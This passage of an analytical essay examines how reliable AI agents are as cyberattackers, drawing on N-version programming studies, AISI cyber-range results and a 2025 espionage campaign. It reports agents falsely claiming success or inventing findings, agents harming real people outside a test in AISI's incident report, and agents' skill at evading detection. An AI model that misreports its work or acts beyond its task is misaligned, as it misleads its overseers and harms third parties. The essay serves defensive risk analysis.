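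Even poor monitoring is therefore valuable against an unreliable agent. Noticing 10% of failures instead of 1% cuts the weakest agent's chance of eventually succeeding from 84% to 34%. The benefit is larger still if some targets are beyond the agent's ability. The agent that succeeds 60% of the time against half its targets and never against the rest averages 30% per attempt. If defenders notice 10% of its failures, its chance of eventually succeeding against a random target is 47%, compared with 81% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time against every target. The chance is lower because the agent keeps failing against the harder half until someone notices.

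Sharing information could help defenders even more. Lohn notes that they vastly outnumber attackers and often pass on warnings automatically. If the first failure noticed anywhere stopped a whole campaign, the expected number of victims before then would be p / ((1 − p)d), or about four for an agent with a 30% success rate when d is 10%. If 1,000 targets each defended themselves alone and the attacker kept trying, about 810 would be compromised. Real warnings are slower and less complete than the first case assumes, so the actual number would be somewhere between the two.

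The model leaves out several possibilities. Some failures, such as an agent inventing a result, may never touch the target's network, so the target cannot notice them. An attacker may return after being discovered or learn from a failure, and a defender may fix the weakness after the first attempt. Nobody has a general estimate of d, which must vary widely because large companies employ people to watch their networks day and night, while most small companies don't.

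Making a monitoring system more sensitive raises d, but it usually also produces more false alarms. A system that examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 already produces 100 false alarms a day. This is the defender's reliability problem again, although a false alarm that only prompts a person to check does much less harm than one that shuts something down.

Watching for failures becomes less useful as agents improve. Against an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, increasing d from 10% to 50% lowers the attacker's chance only from 99% to 95%, and noticing every failure still leaves it at 90%. To lower it further, the defender has to catch runs that are succeeding. If the defender stops a fraction e of these before they do harm, the attacker's chance becomes p(1 − e) / (p + (1 − p)d). For the same agent, with d at 50%, raising e from 0 to 50% lowers the attacker's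 chance from 95% to 47%. Lohn mentions that defenders can gain time to catch these runs by holding risky actions, such as deleting important data or transferring large files, until a person approves them.

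## What does N-version programming show about repeated generation?

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that runs fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Software engineers tested a similar assumption with human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all N versions on every input and uses the most common answer. If the versions fail on different inputs, the most common answer is still correct when one version fails, and nobody has to check the output.

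Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent. If p is that failure rate, at least two versions fail on the same input with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. Voting would then cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of this idea. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

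Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

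The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate pᵢ and calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance:

P(no failures) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one) = P(no failures) × Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

P(two or more) = 1 − P(no failures) − P(exactly one)

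If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 shared failures, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). The actual number was 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

The distance between the universities made no obvious difference, since every common fault in the first analysis involved programs from both. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle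 the points form can be 180 degrees as well as zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that caused the second to fail.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. In their own later experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults detected before the programs were accepted.

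In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment (which may have used unusually hard inputs). The later UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Counting identical faults also misses some shared failures, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also concluded that programs do not fail independently.

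The reply is convincing, partly because Knight and Leveson made a narrow claim. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one program, and never said that voting was useless. Voting among three versions of it cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. Their published rates imply that voting would have cut it to about one per million if the versions had failed independently.

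Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the system can at least report that they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the system can safely stop. Their original paper mentions a Swedish railway system in which signals turn red if two programs disagree, and a stopped train is usually safe. Comparing versions can therefore replace some human checking even when it doesn't produce a right answer, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

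### Why independent attempts fail together

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written entirely independently can still be expected to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine every program that people might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any particular input their failures are independent. Over all the inputs that the programs will meet, we have to take averages, written E:

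P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. A variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

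The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two random programs both fail on 0.37%, 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If one program fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

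The same equation applies to an agent's runs, with tasks in place of inputs. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average failure rate is 50%, and the variance of difficulty is 0.4², or 0.16. The probability that two runs at the same task both fail is therefore 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%.

| | Every task has a 50% success rate | Half have 90%, half have 10% |
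|---|---|---|
| Two runs both fail | 25% | 41% |
| The second run fails if the first did | 50% | 82% |
| At least one of ten runs succeeds | 99.9% | 83% |
| The next run succeeds after ten failures | 50% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on 100 data-processing tasks fit this pattern. It failed 28 of the tasks in all three runs. If its chance of success on every task had equaled its average success rate, and the runs had been independent, it would have failed about three of the 100 tasks in all three runs.

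In the example above, fifty runs would leave only about 0.3% of tasks unsolved, because even the hard tasks have a 10% success rate. Real collections often include much harder tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts by an old family of models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as the attempts increased. The average of that chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because on a few problems the models almost never succeeded.

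The share of unsolved tasks can fall slowly with repeated attempts. For example, if tasks' success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 1/(k + 1) of the tasks remain unsolved after k attempts. That is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100, so each halving of the share takes about twice as many total attempts.

Voting suffers more from hard cases than retrying does. Eckhardt and Lee point out that if 60% of possible programs fail on a given input, adding more versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At a 40% success rate, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of eleven independent runs succeeds, but only a 25% chance that most of them do. Voting's one advantage is that it doesn't need a separate test to identify which run succeeded. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five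 versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

The result changes if the versions come from different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own difficulty function. If these are θ_A and θ_B, then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

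The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can also be negative. If method A fails 10% of the time on half the inputs and 90% on the other half, and method B does the reverse, each fails half the time overall. Both fail together only 9% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible, but real methods may not complement each other this well. The students in the 1986 experiment were free to choose their own algorithms and still made the same mistakes.

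### What happens when language models write the versions?

N-version programming was expensive, so it was used mostly in aircraft, railways and similar systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers have begun to test whether the mistakes in these versions are any more independent than those in versions written by people.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

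Using different languages did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total for all three languages was only 429, so the inputs must have been nearly the same for each language. The main cause was again a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

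Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times and any two better ones could outvote it. Without that program, the single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the worst groups failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs made the same mistake.

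The AI-written code had a lower average failure rate than the students' code, but Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also produced far fewer errors than the one in 1986. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether AI-written code is generally more dependable than code written by people.

Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they could not measure how often repeated runs of one model fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models, mostly small or no longer current, write programs for 224 competition problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt style. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared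 the rest.

On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Even the two models with the least overlap in failures still failed together more often, on average, than expected by chance.

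Some of this shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so it cannot separate a model's tendency to repeat itself from the effect of some tests being hard for most programs. This distinction hardly matters to anyone relying on a vote. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so the figures could differ on a more typical mix of problems.

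Language models also share mistakes outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger collection of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Presumably some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern still holds, better models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones.

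*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On one question, every model picked the same wrong answer from nine wrong options, and on six others, 36 of the 37 models picked the same wrong answer. Such strong agreement could also mean the answer key is wrong.

These overlaps weaken the idea that one AI can check another in place of a person. Kim and colleagues used accurate models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Automatic checking therefore failed where it was most needed, which supports the fourth premise of the reliability limit, that people must check the output. The support is only partial, because comparing several outputs still catches mistakes that the versions don't share.

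Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how quickly extra attempts lose their value. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. With the models, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were unsuited to the job. But if an interview counts as a success, all twenty attempts failed about sixty times as often as they would have if the attempts were independent.

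### Shared failure across many targets

The discussion so far concerns repeated attempts at the same task. In a campaign against many targets, it also matters whether attempts against different targets tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent attacks 100 targets once each, with a 30% chance of success on each, the expected number of successes is 30 either way, but the likely range is much wider if the outcomes are linked in this way.

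If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6, so the attacker can expect about 30 successes, give or take 5. If one common cause decides the outcome of every run, the attacker has a 30% chance of 100 successes and a 70% chance of none. Between these extremes, let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. For n targets and a success rate p, the variance of the number of successes is:

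n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between runs | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, give or take 5 | 300, give or take 14 |
| 0.01 | 30, give or take 6 | 300, give or take 48 |
| 0.1 | 30, give or take 15 | 300, give or take 146 |
| 1 | 0 or 100 | 0 or 1,000 |

Even a weak correlation between runs can leave the success rate of a large campaign uncertain. If runs are independent, going from 100 targets to 1,000 narrows the uncertainty in the success rate from about 5 percentage points to 1.4. With a correlation of 0.1, it stays at about 15 points, and no number of targets would bring it below 14. The earlier estimate that a campaign against 1,000 targets would usually succeed against 270 to 330 of them therefore depends heavily on the runs being independent.

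Differences in difficulty between targets make it less useful to keep trying one target, but they don't make the total across many targets less predictable. The earlier agent that succeeds 60% of the time against half its targets and never against the rest still averages 30 successes out of 100, and the standard deviation falls to 3.5.

Outcomes across targets are correlated only if something they have in common changes the odds for all of them. The targets might run the same software, the model might make the same mistake everywhere, or the model's provider might close the attacker's account. Eckhardt and Lee's equation applies here too, with circumstances in place of inputs. Suppose the success rate is 50% if none of the targets has installed a certain update and 10% if they all have, and the attacker knows only that the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 30%, but the variance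 of 0.04 between the cases gives a correlation of 0.19 (0.04 divided by 0.3 × 0.7). The attacker can then expect 30 successes out of 100, give or take 20.

It is hard to say where real campaigns fall on this scale. The programming experiments show that a model's errors overlap when the input is the same, but each network gives the model a different input. Networks may still share enough software and configuration for the same mistake to recur. A criminal who needs a steady income would prefer independent failures, while one who can get through several failed campaigns might not care, since the average income is the same either way.

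Shared failure also changes how much checking a campaign needs. If 70 of 100 reports are wrong for unrelated reasons, a person may have to examine all 100 to find the 30 that are right. Examining a few could be enough to reject all 70 if they share the same error. Human checking therefore limits a campaign's size most when failures are independent and hard to spot, which is also when the number of successes is easiest to predict.

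When outcomes are strongly shared, defenders see few victims most of the time and occasionally a great many at once. Helping 100 organisations in the same week is harder than helping 30, even if the long-run average number of victims is no higher. But a common cause also gives defenders a single thing to fix. In the software update example, installing the update everywhere would cut the expected number of victims from 50 to 10.

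## How often do AI agents succeed in published cyber tests?

The calculations so far used success rates that were invented or came from office work and programming. Published cyber tests provide some measured rates for cyber tasks, but few repeat a task often enough to measure reliability. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a survey showing that earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times.

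Early results depended heavily on how much help the model had. Erdem describes PentestGPT, a system that left critical decisions to a person. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 try to exploit published software flaws on its own. It succeeded on 87% of them when given a written description of the flaw, and on 7% without one.

Models improved during 2025 but could not yet carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks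 that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI also tested several 2025 models on a complete simulated attack, and none ever reached the end.

### 400 runs against one target

Erdem measured reliability by having four models each attack the same practice server 100 times, with the same instructions and control software. The server had three deliberate weaknesses, and a full success meant exploiting all three within 25 turns.

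| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18–34% |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the per-run success rate, meaning a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Erdem uses Wilson's version. If p̂ is the share of n runs that succeeded, and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

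[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 100 runs, the interval extends about ten percentage points on either side of a rate near 50%. That is narrow enough to separate Gemini and Qwen from each other and from the other two models, but not to separate Claude from GPT-4o-mini.

Server errors, not Claude's choices, caused its 39 shortfalls. Anthropic's servers were overloaded for part of the test and returned errors to 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests. Erdem's software did not retry the failed requests, so 39 runs ended early. An earlier draft of the study counted these errors as refusals by the model, until Erdem checked the full logs. Excluding those runs leaves 61 successes in 61 runs, with an interval of 94–100%. This may slightly overstate Claude's success rate, because slower runs make more requests and so were more likely to hit an error and be excluded.

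Whether to count the 39 failures depends on what the success rate is meant to measure. An attacker relying on Claude that week would have succeeded 61% of the time, whatever the reason for the failures. The errors also clustered. Across all requests, 8.0% failed, but in the recorded sequences one error was immediately followed by another 87.8% of the time. A campaign that depends on one company's servers can therefore lose many runs at once.

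The weaker models failed in different ways. In 52 runs, Qwen declared the attack finished before it was, typically after exploiting one or two of the three weaknesses. These false successes account for 69% of its failures. If Qwen also declared itself finished in all 25 of its successful runs, only about a third of its declarations (25 of 77) were true. GPT-4o-mini ran out of turns in 23 of its 44 failures without claiming to have finished. An operator could discard those 23 runs without reading them, but would have to check each of Qwen's claims.

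Erdem also measured variation separately from error, by counting how many distinct strategies each model used in its 100 runs. Among the three models that ran at the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini used 98, Qwen 69 and Gemini 48. GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a strategy, yet it succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen. Claude ran at a higher temperature by mistake, so Erdem leaves it out of this comparison.

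The success rates probably overstate what these models could do alone. The instructions listed the stages of the attack, and the control software intervened when a run stalled or repeated itself, which Erdem says pushed runs toward completion. Qwen had the full record of each run, while the other models had only the most recent part, so the differences between models partly reflect the set-up.

All four models are now old. All 400 runs had the same target, so the simple formula for repeated attempts applies to Qwen without averaging over easy and hard tasks. Ten independent runs would give Qwen a 94% chance of at least one full success. Its success rate could be zero on a different server, and more runs against this one would not show that.

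### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are a harder test because the agent has to complete a long attack across many computers. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the 32-step range, in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range involving industrial equipment that the first version had failed to solve.

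| Range | Model | Full successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

In the pⁿ model, an agent needs 96.3% accuracy per step to finish a 32-step task 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the success rate over the whole attack, which is the effect Sinha and colleagues described.

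The average of 22 steps gives a rough check of the model. The three successful runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. If every step had a 3.7% chance of ending the run, all ten runs together would have averaged about 18 steps, and the failed runs only 12. Either the later steps were harder than the early ones, or Mythos Preview's true success rate was higher than 30%. A true rate of 45%, which is well inside the interval, would predict an average of 22 even if every step were equally hard.

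Ten runs are also too few to show that the newer version was better on this range. If both versions had the same success rate, a difference at least as large as three against six would occur 37% of the time. The fact that the newer version finished Cooling Tower at all is stronger evidence of improvement.

The three successes show that a model can complete the whole chain without help, which no model had done before, but how often it can do so is still very uncertain. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 20 independent runs if the true rate were 11%, but only three if it were 60%. Uncommon behaviour is even easier to miss in a small number of runs. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took harmful action against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no such action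 43% of the time.

AISI cautioned that the networks in its ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are weakly protected and have no active defenders, and that agents face no penalty for setting off security alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The effect of computing budget

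An agent can fail because it makes a mistake or because the tester stops it before it has finished. Testers usually limit the number of tokens a run may use, so some failures that look like unreliability may be due to that limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how success changes with token budget, using up to twelve models on seven sets of tasks. Two of the sets were AISI cyber tests: 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. Success rose substantially with larger budgets in the cyber tests, as it did in advanced mathematics and several other areas. Newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens, solving tasks that could not be solved at lower budgets and doing so more reliably. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still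 making progress at 100 million tokens.

One of AISI's results shows how a token limit can make a model look unreliable. AISI uses a set of shorter, self-contained tasks to estimate how quickly time horizons are growing, and it allows only 2.5 million tokens per run so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. It did not always succeed on the sixth, but it solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit.

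Those six tasks are a small sample, and success on them did not fully extend to longer attacks. Mythos Preview never failed on the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, yet even its newer version failed four of ten runs on a range that would take an expert about 20 hours. The range may simply contain harder steps. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard.

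To the extent that a larger token budget makes a run succeed, an attacker can pay for reliability without hiring anyone to check the output. This weakens the fourth premise, but only for runs that fail because they reach the budget limit. A larger budget would not have helped Qwen in the 52 runs where the model wrongly treated the task as finished.

In this study's cyber tests, the testers told each model whether it had completed the task, so a model that wrongly believed it had succeeded could carry on. Real targets do not provide this feedback, although the result of an attack is sometimes obvious. McFadyen and colleagues withheld the feedback in their other tests and found that it mattered most for a set of difficult exam questions and a set of software repairs, but they had no such comparison for the cyber tasks. The cyber success rates therefore show how often agents can reach the goal,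 but not how often they would know they had reached it without being told.

### Zero Energy

By late 2026, AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy. Designers of its earlier ranges had included a weak path for models to find, but they planted none in this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could find its own way through a securely designed company network. The security company SpecterOps worked with AISI on the range for five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent's goal was to gain control of the systems the simulated company uses for sensitive commercial research.

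AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer.

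When every run succeeds, the upper end of Wilson's interval is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). The interval is about 76–100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, where the lower end is 12/(12 + 3.84), and about 74–100% for 11 in 11. GPT-6 Astra had also started a twelfth run, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. AISI left this run out. Erdem's headline figure for Claude includes runs that stopped for a similar reason. Counted that way, GPT-6 Astra would have 11 successes in 12 runs and an interval of 65–99%.

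Even with so few runs, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck. If the two models had the same success rate and failed three of their 15 runs in total, the chance that all three failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's only three runs is one in 455.

These test results are much less informative about very high reliability. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of either 76% or 99%. A model would have only a 25% chance of succeeding five times in a row at the lower rate, but a 95% chance at the higher one. Showing that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time would take hundreds of runs.

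GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster than GPT-6 Astra, which the success counts don't show. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have succeeded in most of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed in most.

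A tighter token limit would have mattered even more. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, and under that limit GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero out of twelve. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit, and even the $50 run must have used roughly 22 million if its tokens cost the same on average.

AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses about the target systems, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is relevant to the argument's third premise, that agents cannot always tell when they have failed. An agent that tests its beliefs against the target may discover a wrong one before acting on it. AISI's success counts don't show how many mistakes the models caught this way, but any mistakes they missed in the completed runs did not prevent success.

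### How far does the Zero Energy result carry over?

A confidence interval measures only the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. Repeating the test a thousand times would shrink the interval, but it wouldn't remove the differences between the range and a real network, several of which AISI lists.

The most awkward problem is a mistake in the range's network settings, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. All twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took place on a network with this mistake, so they don't show how often the model would succeed without it. The advantage was evidently not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and failed every time, but it may still have removed one of the hardest parts of the attack.

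AISI also turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The test's goal was narrow, so an attacker who wanted to find and remove particular files, or to stay in the network for months, would have had more work to do after the point where the test ended.

The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released versions. Those safeguards may not offer practical protection for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tests.

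It is less clear which way the network itself biases the result. Zero Energy is small, runs entirely on the company's own machines, and has no real users or leftover old systems. Most organisations rely on cloud services, which AISI did not simulate and which the models might have found harder or easier to attack. Old and neglected systems usually make a network easier to attack. A real company with weaker security than Zero Energy could be an easier target even though its network is larger and messier. AISI adds that bigger budgets, better software around the model or a person guiding it could improve the models' results.

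Another evaluator, Irregular, tested one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but made no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. This need not contradict AISI's result, since the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. Still, 11 successes in 11 runs on one network are weak evidence about well-protected networks in general.

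Irregular's tests of separate skills also show that a model can score high on short tasks and still fail a long attack. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but it failed every run of Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both skills. A model that succeeds at 94% of such tasks would complete 32 in a row only 14% of the time.

### Tests with nobody watching

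The largest difference between these ranges and a well-defended company is that nobody responded to the attacks. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system doing their job. An agent could make mistakes for 15 hours without anyone investigating.

In the earlier model of repeated attempts, a defender noticed failed runs. A successful run can also contain smaller mistakes, any of which might reveal the attack. Suppose an agent always succeeds when nobody is watching, but makes 20 mistakes per run that a defender could notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each mistake, and stops the attack as soon as one is noticed, the agent succeeds in 82% of its runs (0.99²⁰). At 5% it succeeds in 36%, and at 10% in 12%. An agent with a perfect score on an unwatched network could therefore still fail often on a watched one. The figure of 20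 mistakes is invented, and nobody has published a count for Zero Energy.

The only published figures here on avoiding detection come from Irregular, whose tests include an evasion category. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% in that category, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it did better than Sol in the other two. This suggests that evasion, the skill most relevant to a defended network, has improved less than the others. The averages come from separate tasks, so they don't give the chance that an agent would go unnoticed throughout an attack.

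RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues for tests that include active defenders, because capture-the-flag tasks may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges. Such tests could record how often an agent is caught as well as how often it reaches its goal, and an attacker who must avoid detection would need to know both.

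## What have real attacks shown?

In a real attack, defenders may be watching, and no tester tells the agent whether it has succeeded. Reports of real attacks are therefore more informative about the reliability limit than test scores, although they contain far fewer numbers. They are most useful when they describe how an agent's mistakes affected the attacker and who, if anyone, checked its work.

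### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and it confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

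Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Because of these false successes, the hackers had to check every result carefully. Anthropic's report doesn't say how often Claude produced false successes, how long the checking took, or whether these errors explain why so few intrusions succeeded. Many of the targets may have been well defended. Anthropic also closed the hackers' accounts as it found them, which may have ended some attacks early.

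People also approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen login details and choosing which data to take. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours on an attack and a person spent 2–10 minutes approving it. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent 5–20 minutes approving the data to take. If each of the 30 targets had needed both approvals once, they would have taken one person at most 15 hours, or about two working days. These approvals alone can't have kept the campaign to 30 targets, though checking false results may have taken much longer.

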